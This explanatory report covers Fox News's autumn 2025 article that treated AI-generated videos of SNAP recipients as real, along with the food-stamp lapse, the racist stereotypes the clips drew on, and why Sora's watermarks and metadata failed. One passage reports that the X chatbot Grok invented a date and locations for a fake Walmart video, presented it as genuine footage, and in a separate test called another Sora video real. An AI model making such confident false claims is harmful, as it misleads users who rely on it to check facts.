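# The Fox News story built on AI-generated food-stamp videos, autumn 2025

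## Food stamps, the November 2025 lapse and the new video tools

On 31 October 2025 the website of Fox News, the conservative American news channel, reported that people on food stamps were threatening to ransack shops once their payments stopped. The article was based on viral video clips, at least some of which were made with AI video generators. Fox rewrote the article under a new headline and later took it down. The payments were in fact about to stop, and the clips drew on a caricature of welfare recipients that is about fifty years old.

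### Who receives SNAP

"Food stamps" is the old name for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-aid program in the United States. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it and the federal government pays for the benefits, while state agencies take applications and work out what each household gets. An average of 41.7 million people a month, about one American in eight, received SNAP benefits in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), according to the USDA's latest yearly statistical report on the program, *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (Ward and Monkovic, 2026).

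Recipients spend their benefits with an Electronic Benefits Transfer (EBT) card, which works at the checkout much like a debit card but pays only for eligible food. It doesn't cover alcohol, tobacco or pet food, or, in most places, hot food. Each state sends a contractor a file listing households and amounts, the contractor loads the cards, and a federal line of credit reimburses the shops. If a state holds back the file, the contractor can't load the benefits.

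The average household on food stamps received $341 a month in 2024, or $183 a person, about six dollars a day. Households with children received $593 on average, because they are larger. Children make up 39 percent of recipients, and people aged 60 or over another 20 percent. Many recipients are retired or disabled, which helps explain why only about 28 percent of households had earnings from work. Among households with children, 54 percent did.

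White people are the largest group, at 35.5 percent of recipients. Black people make up 24.7 percent, Hispanic people of any race 16.5 percent, Asian people 4.3 percent and Native Americans 1.3 percent. Race is missing from the files for one recipient in six. Leaving those people out raises the White and Black shares to roughly 43 and 30 percent. Black recipients would outnumber White recipients only if those with no recorded race were overwhelmingly Black.

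Arguments about cheating in SNAP often confuse recipient fraud, trafficking and payment errors. Recipient fraud means lying to get benefits, for instance by hiding a wage. Trafficking means selling benefits for cash, typically to a shopkeeper who rings up a false purchase and keeps a cut. A payment error occurs whenever a state pays a household the wrong amount, which can happen without any cheating if a caseworker mistypes a figure. The national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent (USDA 2026), well above the 6 percent threshold that Congress has set. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments. When USDA (2025) published the previous year's rate, 10.93 percent, it complained of waste in the states but described the number as "not a measure of program fraud". The rate therefore doesn't mean that one recipient in ten is cheating. It doesn't measure trafficking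 either, since a household can sell benefits that the state calculated correctly.

### The lapse, October and November 2025

Congress passed no regular budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2025, and much of the federal government shut down. On 30 September, the USDA had published a plan to keep SNAP running, if necessary from a contingency reserve that Congress had already set aside, and it funded October's benefits. *Memorandum and Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Motions* (Talwani, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in Massachusetts, describes how the department then reversed itself. On 10 October it told states to hold their November files because the money would not cover 42 million people. On 24 October it suspended all November benefits, arguing that the law did not allow it to spend the reserve on them. States could not easily pay for the benefits themselves because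 the federal government would not reimburse them, according to *SNAP November Impact of the Government Lapse*, a USDA memo on the website of Montana's health department.

Around 26 October, the USDA posted a banner on its website warning that no food-stamp benefits would go out on 1 November, CBS News reported. "Bottom line, the well has run dry," the department wrote. The banner also blamed Senate Democrats for the shutdown. It gave the whole country several days' notice of the lapse.

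Twenty-five states and governors, along with the District of Columbia, sued in Massachusetts on 28 October, and cities, churches, unions and charities sued in Rhode Island two days later. Both groups won on 31 October. In Massachusetts, Judge Indira Talwani held that the USDA had misread the law on the reserve and gave it until 3 November to report whether it would pay at least reduced benefits. In Rhode Island, Judge John McConnell ordered the government from the bench to pay as soon as possible. His written order of 1 November, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Appendix* (2025) reproduces, required the government to make either full payment by 3 November or partial payment by 5 November.

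On the day Fox published its article, nobody had yet missed a November payment, and two federal courts had just ruled against the suspension. Benefits still failed to arrive on 1 November, and within days food banks across the country saw a surge of people, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The Spokesman-Review reported that funding for the program had lapsed for the first time in its 60-year history.

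The government chose partial payment, and on 4 November the USDA told states to cut maximum benefits by half. An analyst for the Rhode Island plaintiffs calculated that this cut would leave about $1.5 billion of the reserve unspent. On the evening of 5 November the department conceded an error and changed the cut to 35 percent. Talwani later wrote that the 50 percent figure "appears to have been pulled out of thin air". On 6 November McConnell found that recipients still had not received their benefits and ordered full payment by the next day.

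On 7 November the USDA told states that it was preparing to pay in full. Wisconsin had already done so, refilling recipients' cards just after midnight. That evening Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson temporarily suspended McConnell's orders so that an appeals court could consider them (Jackson, 2025, *Order*). On 8 November the USDA instructed states to "immediately undo" any steps they had taken towards full payment.

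The lapse ended after Congress passed a funding bill, which President Trump signed on 12 November, ending a 43-day shutdown (Freking, Cappelletti and Brown, *Trump makes it official*, 2025). By then about two-thirds of the states had issued only partial benefits or none, according to an Associated Press count in Marshall Independent's *States scramble to send full SNAP food benefits to millions of people* (2025). On 13 November the USDA told states to pay the rest promptly. It confirmed the same day that money for the full fiscal year was available, according to the National Governors Association's *SNAP HR1 Implementation and Shutdown Timeline* (2026). Some states paid within a day, but Illinois expected to need until 20 November.

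The recipients reporters interviewed in these weeks talked mostly about bills. A social services worker in Maine, who received about $600 a month in SNAP benefits, told CBS News that the family would have to choose which bills to put off. Lee Harris, a father of three in Arkansas whose spouse had lost a job a few months earlier, accepted help from his temple but avoided the food pantry because he thought other families needed it more.

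### The welfare queen

The "welfare queen", the image of a Black woman who lives well by cheating public assistance, has long had a place in American politics. Ronald Reagan spread it during his 1976 presidential campaign with the story of a Chicago woman who, he told audiences, had "80 names, 30 addresses, 12 Social Security cards" and collected food stamps, among much else. The political scientist Franklin Gilliam quotes the speech in *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment* (Nieman Reports, 1999). The woman was Linda Taylor, and police had arrested her for welfare fraud, but Reagan's story made her exceptional case into a stereotype of welfare recipients.

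The stereotype lasted beyond the campaign. The political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock argued in *The Politics of Disgust* (2004) that it shaped the debate over the 1996 welfare reform, which put time limits and work requirements on cash aid. News pictures helped keep it going. Gilliam cites content analyses by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that 65 percent of network television stories about welfare featured African Americans. Black women were a little over 10 percent of welfare recipients in the census figures Gilliam gives for the period.

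Gilliam wanted to know how such pictures affect viewers. At a Los Angeles shopping mall, he paid participants $15 each to watch an 11-minute newscast with commercials and fill in a questionnaire. He randomly assigned them to four groups. For three of the groups, the middle of the newscast included an invented report about "Rhonda Germaine", a mother who worried about how the new welfare laws would affect her children. One group saw a still photograph of a White Rhonda, another saw a Black Rhonda, and the third saw no picture of her. The control group saw no welfare story. The photograph appeared twice, for about five seconds each time, and was the only difference between the versions of the report.

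He then compared the answers of the White participants. Nearly 80 percent of those who had seen the Black Rhonda correctly remembered her race, compared with fewer than half of those who had seen the White one. The Black Rhonda raised opposition to welfare spending by 5 percent and the tendency to blame welfare on individual failings by 10 percent, compared with the White Rhonda. Unexpectedly, hostility towards Black people was highest among viewers of the White Rhonda, 12 percent higher than among viewers of the Black Rhonda and 23 percent higher than among those who saw no picture.

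Gilliam's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that these viewers held Black women responsible for the plight of a White woman whom they valued more. The article mentions 136 people in the part of the study that tested recall but gives neither a total nor the size of each group, so a difference of 5 percent deserves little weight. The memory result is larger and easier to interpret. Viewers remembered the picture that fitted what they already believed about welfare and often forgot the one that did not. If the odd result for the White Rhonda is real, it suggests that a story about welfare can stir up feeling against Black people without showing a Black person.

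### Sora 2 and its labels

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, the day before the shutdown began. A user typed a description of a scene and got back a short video with synchronized speech and sound effects. Earlier generators had struggled to match sound to picture and to make objects move and fall realistically. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, listed both among the improvements. The model came with a phone app, which was initially invitation-only. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, users could scroll through a feed of other people's videos, remix them, and insert themselves into a scene after briefly recording their face and voice.

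OpenAI blocked the tool from making videos of public figures and of other real people who had not agreed to appear, and it barred users from uploading photographs that showed a realistic person. These limits protected real people but did not prevent videos of invented ones, such as a shopper shouting at a cashier. OpenAI also tested its filters against prompts in six categories, including violence, hate and political persuasion, but fabricated news footage of ordinary people was not one of them. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content is hard for automatic filters to catch because it depends on context, and it relied on labels to address that problem.

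An outsider could check for two signs that a video came from Sora. Every video carried a visible watermark at launch, as OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), and on downloaded videos the mark moved around the frame, which makes it harder to crop out. Every video was also supposed to carry provenance metadata in C2PA, an industry-standard format. This metadata is a signed record inside the file that identifies the tool that made it, and viewers see it only if they open the file in software that can read it. OpenAI also had search tools for tracing a clip back to Sora, but these were internal.

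Neither label reliably stays with a video when it is shared. The watermark is part of the picture, so anyone with editing software can blur or cover it. The Verge described a TikTok clip, styled as security-camera footage, in which a man catches a baby that has fallen from a window. It had almost two million views and what looked like a blurred Sora watermark. TikTok had not visibly labelled it as AI-generated, and thousands of commenters were arguing over whether it was real.

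The metadata is stored in the file and doesn't alter the picture, so any step that writes a new file can lose it. A screen recording loses it because it copies only what is on the screen. OpenAI's help page *C2PA in ChatGPT images* acknowledges that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove such data. A valid C2PA record is good evidence that a clip is synthetic, but a missing one shows very little, particularly once the clip has passed through several accounts.

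The labels may not always have been there to begin with. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of the metadata in Sora 2 videos and concludes that OpenAI's claim about C2PA was false. It also notes that subscribers to the $200-a-month "Pro" plan could download videos without the visible mark. One person ran these tests, and they do not establish how many videos went out unlabelled. The exemption for Pro subscribers matters more in practice, because it gave them a copy with no visible mark to blur.

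OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

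## The fake food-stamp videos and how they spread

By late October 2025, people were using Sora and rival tools to make videos about food stamps. The clips spread just as the USDA was warning that payments would stop. KFF, a health-policy research organisation that also monitors false claims on social media, found several that drew millions of views within days. According to KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, most of the videos showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits.

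### The "Atlanta lady"

The best-documented clip is 15 seconds long. A reporter holding a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviews a woman on a pavement. The woman says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. "Folks say we're taking advantage, but that's how we get by," she adds, and the reporter closes by mentioning the frustration in downtown Atlanta. Neither woman exists, though Fox 5 is a real local television station. The sale she describes would be food-stamp trafficking, and $2,500 is more than seven times the average household's monthly benefit in 2024.

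The TikTok account what.if1411 posted the clip on 28 October with the hashtag "#AI" in the caption and the words "AI-generated" below it. The account's profile called it "the channel of possibilities". Lead Stories, a fact-checking website, had found all of this by 30 October. As Duke explained in *Fact Check* (2025), the site also searched Fox 5's website for the reporter and the interview and found neither. A veteran of the station's newsroom did not recognise the reporter in the clip. None of these checks required special software. By then, however, people had copied the video to other platforms without the AI label.

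AfroTech, drawing on the technology site Futurism, reported that one TikTok post of the clip, which has since disappeared, reached nearly 500,000 views and that total views passed 1.7 million. Mila Joy, a right-wing influencer with more than 427,000 followers on X, wrote of the clip, "What an absolute SCAM."

The New York Times analysed more than 3,000 comments on a TikTok video in which a woman tells a television reporter about selling food stamps for cash. The newspaper did not name the account, but its description of the video fits the Atlanta clip. Nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if the video were real, according to the newspaper, and hundreds of them called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, under the title *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*.

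That figure is a rough estimate. The Times used AI tools to help sort the comments, and its article gives no error rate. Many such comments are hard for anyone to sort. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online — And Everyone Should Be Alarmed* quotes a viewer's comment on a YouTube clip of a Black woman who claims to sell her benefits: "That's why the government is taking [SNAP] away". The commenter may have been fooled, or may have known the clip was fake but believed it showed something that really happens. Commenters are also a poor sample of viewers, since angry people are more likely to comment and someone who spots a fake may just scroll on. The analysis is good evidence that many people were fooled, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of viewers were.

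Some viewers knew the videos were fake and didn't mind. The sociologist Nadiya Ali describes people who, when told that a clip was AI-generated, answered "But that is what is happening" (Ali, in *How AI resurrects racist stereotypes and disinformation — and why fact-checking isn’t enough*). Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) mentions a user who admitted that a video they had shared was fake but still urged others to share it because it fitted their views about food-stamp fraud. Labeling the footage as fake could not correct these people's mistake, which was about food-stamp recipients.

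### Declined cards

Many of the other clips show a Black woman shouting because her EBT card doesn't work. The TikTok account Impossible_ASMR1 made a series of them. The AI-generated women in its videos try to pay with the card in coffee shops, offer it as identification when the police stop them, and argue with a server on an Air Force base, according to The Root's *Racist AI Videos of Black Women Complaining About Their EBT Cards*.

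Jeremy Carrasco, who makes videos teaching people to recognise AI footage, analysed one of the account's clips, in which a woman yells at the camera with her family behind her. He pointed out that one child is missing half an arm, other children stand frozen for no reason, and some of the figures warp into each other. He also noticed that the account had used the same script three other times with different women. He thought angry viewers had missed the errors in the background because they were focused on the woman.

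The declined-card joke predates both the shutdown and Sora 2. In one clip, a woman in a hair bonnet shouts at a clerk in a government office who can't reload her card, and asks how she is supposed to pay for her six children's Happy Meals. She then phones a friend to say a second card has arrived and the children can stay home and eat watermelon. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women Yelling* reports that the clip first appeared in July 2025 and went viral again as the lapse approached. The clip's hashtags included "#veo3", which suggests that the maker used Veo 3, Google's video generator. Sora 2 later made such clips easier to produce in quantity.

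The fake videos were often set at checkouts. Tom Mould, a folklorist at Rollins College who interviewed food-stamp recipients for a book about welfare stories, told HuffPost that the grocery store is where many Americans suspect fraud. They see a stranger swipe an EBT card and judge what is in the trolley. A fake video set at a checkout therefore resembles something viewers may believe they have already seen.

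### Walmart riots, old footage and staged rants

By 30 October, another video was circulating that appeared to show crowds rioting and looting a Walmart because the government had cut off food stamps. Media Bias Fact Check (2025), a website that summarises other organisations' fact checks, listed it as AI-generated and noted that there were no reports of widespread looting over the cuts. False rumours about Walmart were already spreading. On 29 October, *Keep your grocery carts rolling; Walmart is not closing to in-store shoppers* (Tuquero, 2025) debunked viral claims that the chain would close its stores to shoppers on 1 November and sell only online. The trade publication Grocery Dive described videos of Walmart car parks that looked deserted, posted with claims that the stores had closed.

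A second Walmart fake, posted on X on 2 November, came with the comment "And so the great SNAP war of 2025 begins." The soundtrack is full of shouting, including "Trump cut us off, man, we gotta eat!" Another user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, when and where the video was filmed. Grok replied that it dated from 12 October 2013 and showed Walmart stores in Mansfield and Springhill, Louisiana, during an EBT glitch that had allowed unlimited purchases. It added that someone seemed to have edited the audio to refer to the 2025 cuts.

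Nobody had filmed the video. As the camera makes one full turn, the ceiling and lighting on the left side of the store change, and the lettering on the exit sign is garbled. Schenk, in *Fact Check*, lists these errors and reports that an AI detector put the chance that the clip contained AI-generated material at 99.9 percent. Grok's answer was especially misleading because it called the post deceptive and gave an exact date and two place names, yet presented the footage as real. The Decoder reported that in a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, Grok called a different Sora video real, saying it came from "Sora News", a news programme that doesn't exist.

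Old footage with a new caption also circulated in the same weeks. On 3 November a post on X said that "No SNAP November" was heating up and showed two women loading two trolleys of goods into a car, supposedly after robbing a BJ's warehouse store in Concord, North Carolina. Malashenko found in *Fact Check* (2025) that the video had been online since at least the summer of 2024. A temporary number plate in the video had an expiry date of 9 September 2024. The video's original post did not mention food stamps, and a police communications officer in Concord knew of no such incident. An AI detector would not have exposed the false claim, because the footage was genuine and only the caption was false.

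Real people also acted out the stereotype on camera. A woman who posts on TikTok as court.ney._x0 complained in August 2025 that the government had cut her benefits from $4,300 a month to $19, that she had six children to feed and that she refused to get a job. She had explained in January that "95% of my content is satire". The amounts also showed that the complaint wasn't real. The maximum SNAP benefit for a family of seven was $1,571 a month, and the housing aid she appeared to be counting goes directly to landlords, not onto EBT cards (Miller, in *Fact Check*). As the November lapse approached, The Root found commenters who believed another of her rants. Her performances and the clip of the Concord car park gave viewers much the same impression as the Sora videos, though neither used AI.

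### Why the labels failed

OpenAI's plan for deceptive clips relied on labels, and by the end of October two tests had shown how poorly social media platforms displayed them. The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, checked that the file carried provenance metadata naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which viewers had to click to see. All eight platforms removed the metadata, so viewers could not have checked it themselves (The Washington Post, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025).

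The Post used a single clip. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published a much larger audit on 23 October. For the audit, it put up 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok, where many of the food-stamp clips started, labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. The person who posted the Atlanta clip therefore probably added its "AI-generated" notice. Anyone who reposted the clip could leave the notice off.

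Results had improved by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

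The remaining gaps came largely from incompatible formats. Meta marks its AI images with a tag in the ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google use different versions of C2PA. LinkedIn read C2PA but ignored Meta's kind of tag, and Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of C2PA. The companies could fix all of this by agreeing on which formats to write and read.

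Better reading of metadata would not have done much about the food-stamp copies, though. Both audits tested fresh files, but a copied clip has often already lost its metadata. Sora videos could lose it the first time someone saved them. A writer for The Decoder found that the app's download button kept the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. The New York Times found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube without the automatic label, and noted that labels sometimes appear only after thousands or even millions of people have watched.

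A visible mark doesn't always help either. Ali quotes the journalist Joe Wilkins, who observed that food-stamp clips "clearly labeled with a Sora watermark" had still drawn nearly 500,000 views on TikTok. People scrolling on a phone may miss a small logo, and some who see it will share the clip anyway.

OpenAI did not answer when HuffPost asked whether the food-stamp videos broke its rules. It told the Times that it prohibits deceptive uses of Sora and acts against violators, and that Sora was one of dozens of such tools, many without safeguards. The company argued that deceptive content "requires an ecosystem-wide effort". The point about other tools is fair, given the clip tagged as Veo 3. But the reply does not settle HuffPost's question, because a clip that its maker openly labels as AI may not count as deceptive under OpenAI's rules, even if copies later deceive most of the people who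 see them.

### Who made the clips, and why

The people behind the clips used anonymous accounts or invented names, so their motives have to be inferred from their behavior. Most of the evidence suggests that they wanted attention. Carrasco found that Impossible_ASMR1 had published eight unsuccessful AI posts and then gone quiet for three months before it began posting about EBT cards. An account with a political mission would be less likely to begin that way. The caption on the Happy Meal clip was an advertisement that read "Want to make an AI video just like this?" and directed readers to a link in the account's profile.

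Carrasco calls the clips rage bait. They work by angering viewers into commenting, which helps the videos spread. "So you actually have a role in its virality," he told HuffPost. Angry comments that correct a video can help its maker as much as those that agree with it. TikTok and other platforms also let some users earn money from such interactions. Rianna Walcott, associate director of the Black Communication and Technology Lab, described the result to Axios as "more of the outrage farming that we've always seen". The reporting documents reach as a motive, but money is only a likely one because no report shows what any maker earned.

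Carrasco tried to shame one of the TikTok accounts, writing that it would not get paid enough to make the damage worthwhile. The owner never replied but deleted the video. This is only one case, but it is consistent with someone who wanted clicks and didn't care much about the message.

Nobody has shown that the food-stamp clips were part of a coordinated influence campaign. The Times reported that it was not clear whether inauthentic accounts had helped drive the conversations around them. The suspicion is reasonable, since Russian disinformation operations were using Sora videos that same autumn. Partisans did share the clips, but they could have done so without coordinating with the makers.

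### "Digital blackface"

Critics of the food-stamp clips, including Ali and many X users, call them "digital blackface", after the stage practice in which White performers darkened their skin and played caricatures of Black people. The Atlanta station WSB-TV used *‘Digital blackface’* as a headline. Axios defines the term as a non-Black person creating a Black or brown character online, either for likes and reposts or for malicious disinformation. Video generators supply a Black face and voice, so the creator no longer has to imitate anyone. In the EBT clips, the characters speak what The Root calls exaggerated African American Vernacular English.

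By that definition, the charge depends on who made the clips, and for most of them nobody knows. Regardless of who made the clips, the critics' main objection is that someone has put old insults into the mouth of an invented Black woman so that she appears to confirm them herself. Ali lists lines from the clips, such as "I only eat steak, I need my funds", and argues that each one stands for a supposed moral failing of the welfare queen.

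Observers disagree somewhat about how much the videos add to the stereotype. KFF argues that AI gives old myths new visual "evidence". Anna Branch, a sociologist at Rutgers University, thinks the audience was already convinced. "People didn't need videos," Branch told The American Prospect (2025). "They believed it on word, on sight." The viewers who defended clips they knew were fake support Branch's view. But Gilliam's 1990s experiment suggested that even a photograph shown for a few seconds could shift some attitudes, so a video may do some harm among people who are less sure of their opinions. Nobody has run a similar experiment with the food-stamp clips.

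A video generator learns from huge numbers of existing videos, so the caricature could in principle come from the model rather than the person typing the prompt. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, tested the first version of Sora for this kind of bias. They used neutral prompts of the form "A video of the face of a/an ... on a gray background" and made 30 five-second videos for each group of people. They also made videos from pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "murder".

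An image-recognition model then turned 20 frames of each video into lists of numbers, which the researchers averaged. For every video of a person, they calculated its average similarity to the pleasant videos minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. The difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, gives an effect size, *d*. By convention, a *d* above 0.8 is large.

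White people came out as more "pleasant" than Black people, with a *d* of 1.13, and the gap among men was 1.41. The gap between Black and White women was only 0.24, slightly in Black women's favour and not statistically significant. So the study found a clear racial bias in Sora, but not against Black women, the group that the food-stamp clips caricature. When the researchers asked for a worker without giving a race, the videos leaned slightly White on average even for jobs they had chosen as typically Black, such as cashier. If prompts about food stamps gave similar results, a maker who wanted a Black woman would have had to ask for one.

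That is a guess, because Sun and colleagues did not test prompts about welfare, and the words "food stamps" might make the model more likely to generate a Black face. They also studied silent portraits from the older Sora. In the 2025 clips, much of the stereotype is in the dialogue and accent, which Sora 2 generates along with the picture and can invent from a loose description. To find out, someone would need the original prompts, or would have to give Sora 2 a neutral request for a shopper whose EBT card is declined, repeatedly, and count how often the shopper is Black.

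The posts show some deliberate choices. The uploader of the Happy Meal clip named the woman "Lakisha" and added "#keisha" to the hashtags, and Impossible_ASMR1 used the same script for a series of invented women.

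## The Fox News article: published, rewritten, removed

The New York Post reported before Fox did that food-stamp recipients were threatening to loot shops. Its 28 October story quoted several TikTok users who vowed to fill their carts and leave without paying. Awesome Capital's *SNAP recipients on TikTok threaten to start looting grocery stores* (2025) is a blog's copy of that story. Nobody has established whether the speakers were real or whether they received food stamps.

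Around 30 October, FOX Business published *Walmart addresses social media rumors that it will close stores*. The article repeated a claim from the Post that officials in New York knew of looting threats against Walmart and other grocers, but most of it covered Walmart's denial that it would close and TikTok's removal of the videos that had spread the rumour. Fox's own business journalists had therefore just reported that false stories about the lapse were spreading on TikTok.

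### From posting to removal

Fox News posted its article in mid-afternoon on Friday 31 October, according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, which cites an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. The article carried the byline of a freelance production assistant. That same day, people on X, including the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker, objected that the clips were AI-generated.

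By Saturday 1 November, Fox had rewritten the article and added an editor's note, Raw Story's *Fox News mocked after network ‘fell for racist AI video’* reported. The exact time of the rewrite is unknown. CNN reporter Andrew Kaczynski posted screenshots of the old and new headlines that Saturday. TheWrap asked Fox for comment on Sunday and got no immediate reply.

The article stayed up for at least a few more days. Black Enterprise's *Fake News! Fox News Falls For Racist AI Video Of Black Woman* (2025) still treated it as online on 4 November. Grocery Dive reported that it appeared to be gone in a story written before the shutdown ended on 12 November, so Fox probably removed it between those dates. A spokesperson later confirmed the removal to The New York Times but "did not elaborate", according to the Times article reprinted in The Star.

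The two versions differed in almost everything except the web address and the date.

| | Original, 31 October | Rewrite, by 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown" | "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral" |
| Subheading | "One mother claims taxpayers must feed her children as SNAP benefits face cuts" | "SNAP benefits ended on November 1 due to shutdown" |
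| Opening | Recipients were outraged, and some were "even threatening to ransack stores" | "What appears to be an artificially generated video" had gone viral |
| Quotations | Given as the words of real recipients | Fewer, with a statement that the videos appeared to be AI-generated |
| Brett Cooper's reaction | Included | Cut |
| Editor's note | None | At the bottom |
| Date shown | 31 October | 31 October |

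Cooper, a Fox News contributor, had called one of the clips "insane" on her YouTube channel and scolded the woman in it for being irresponsible, apparently believing she existed. The original article quoted her comments as a reaction to a real person.

The rewrite shows signs of haste. Blavity pointed out that the article was dated 31 October but now described a 1 November event in the past tense. Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* noted that the text still attributed a complaint to "the same woman", although by Fox's new account she probably did not exist.

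### The clips Fox cited

Descriptions of the original article mention at least four clips. In the one that drew the most ridicule, a woman says the shutdown means "I can't get my SNAPs for next month". She asks how she is supposed to feed her seven children and says she has "seven different baby daddies". Cooper discussed this clip. Fox's rewrite called it AI-generated, and nobody seems to have disputed that.

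A second clip showed a mother who said it was "the taxpayer's responsibility to take care of my kids" and complained that her TikTok followers had not sent her money. In its rewrite, Fox kept the quotation and said that this video also appeared to be AI-generated.

In a third video, a woman threatened to steal groceries. Wilkins's *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People* describes what is probably the same clip, in which a shopper shouts "They cut my food stamps" at an employee and refuses to pay. The match is uncertain because Futurism, which published the article, later corrected several of its references to particular videos without listing the changes.

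In the last clip, according to Grocery Dive, a Walmart employee said he had gone home because people were "bum-rushing" the store and stealing over changes to SNAP. A very similar story had been going around TikTok in October. The Daily Dot's *Viral videos claim expiration of government SNAP benefits in November* traced it to users retelling what an unnamed Walmart worker had supposedly said, and found no credible report of such looting. One of the most popular comments asked why nobody had filmed it. The USDA had also funded October's benefits, so shoppers had not yet missed a payment. Fox may have cited the worker's own video or one of the retellings. Blavity's description of the rewrite doesn't mention the clip, which suggests that Fox dropped it.

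Later accounts often say, incorrectly, that Fox "aired" the videos. Fox published the story on its website, and no broadcast of it has been documented. The error appears in the title of the OECD's *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos*, an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summary is marked as AI-generated. TheWrap may have added to the confusion by referring to "on-air" commentary from a Fox contributor, when the remarks it described came from Cooper's YouTube channel.

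The other error appears in Cohen's *Sora AI's Slippery Slope*, which says that Fox used the fake Atlanta interview about selling benefits. None of the passages that other outlets quoted from the original article mentions a television reporter or a sale of benefits. The New York Times wrote only that Fox fell for "a similar fake video".

### The woman who may have been real

HuffPost reported that one of the TikToks linked in Fox's article included a real woman, edited so that she appeared to call her child the taxpayer's responsibility, "without the context that she was kidding". If so, the original article presented her joke as a sincere demand, and Fox's correction was also wrong because it presented her as probably fake.

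The evidence for this is weak. HuffPost made the claim in two bracketed sentences, without naming the woman, linking to the unedited video or explaining how it had identified her. No other outlet appears to have confirmed it. The evidence that the clip was AI-generated isn't strong either. Raw Story and Futurism both reported that it appeared to be AI-generated, but they were quoting Fox's rewrite, so their reports aren't independent evidence. Fox did not publish its reasons.

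HuffPost's version is at least plausible, because something similar had already happened to court.ney._x0, the TikTok performer of satirical rants about benefits. Lead Stories reported that in January 2025 she told her followers she had found her own face in a YouTube video about a "Welfare Fraudster". There is no evidence that she is the woman in the Fox clip, but her case shows how easily a satirical rant can pass as evidence of fraud once someone else reposts it. Fox and HuffPost could also both be partly right, if the TikTok mixed real and generated footage. The unedited original would probably settle the matter. Until somebody produces it, the clip is best described as disputed, and Techdirt's statement that the story rested "entirely" on AI-generated videos is too strong.

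### What grocers saw

Fox's headline was about threats, so the absence of looting doesn't by itself disprove it. But a threat to "ransack stores" matters mainly if someone might carry it out, and the people who work to prevent supermarket theft were fairly calm.

Doug Baker, a vice president of the American food retailers' trade association FMI, told Grocery Dive that its council of theft-prevention specialists was "optimistically cautious" and saw no reason to add security because of the suspension. Its members had plans ready, such as putting more staff at the entrances or limiting self-checkout, but "as of right now, there's been no change". Barbara Staib of the National Association for Shoplifting Prevention saw some risk. She recalled that shoplifting rose temporarily in the 2008-2009 recession, but attributed this to frightened people behaving badly under economic stress, not to professional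 theft or organised looting. She advised shops to carry on as usual and be a little more alert.

Neither of them offered theft figures, and a trade association has reason not to frighten customers. But grocers also have reason to protect their stock, and their public complaints during the lapse were about lost sales. A grocer in Kittanning, Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2025) that SNAP brought in 25 percent of the store's revenue, and that even customers without benefits were spending less because the shutdown worried them. Grocers typically make only one or two cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so losing a quarter of revenue would quickly hurt a small chain.

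Some of the supposed footage of theft was old. An Instagram post of 30 October blamed the food-stamp cuts for a robbery, but Lead Stories traced its video to April 2022, when a witness in Temple, Texas, filmed people wheeling a cart of stolen meat out of a supermarket.

The best evidence for the headline is the New York Post's claim that officials in New York had reported looting threats. If those officials had specific threats in mind, a reporter could have asked what they were, who had made them and whether the police took them seriously. The passages quoted from Fox's article contain no such reporting.

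### Was the editor's note enough?

In the note, Fox acknowledged that the article had "previously reported on some videos that appear to have been generated by AI" and had done so "without noting that". The note ended, "This has been corrected."

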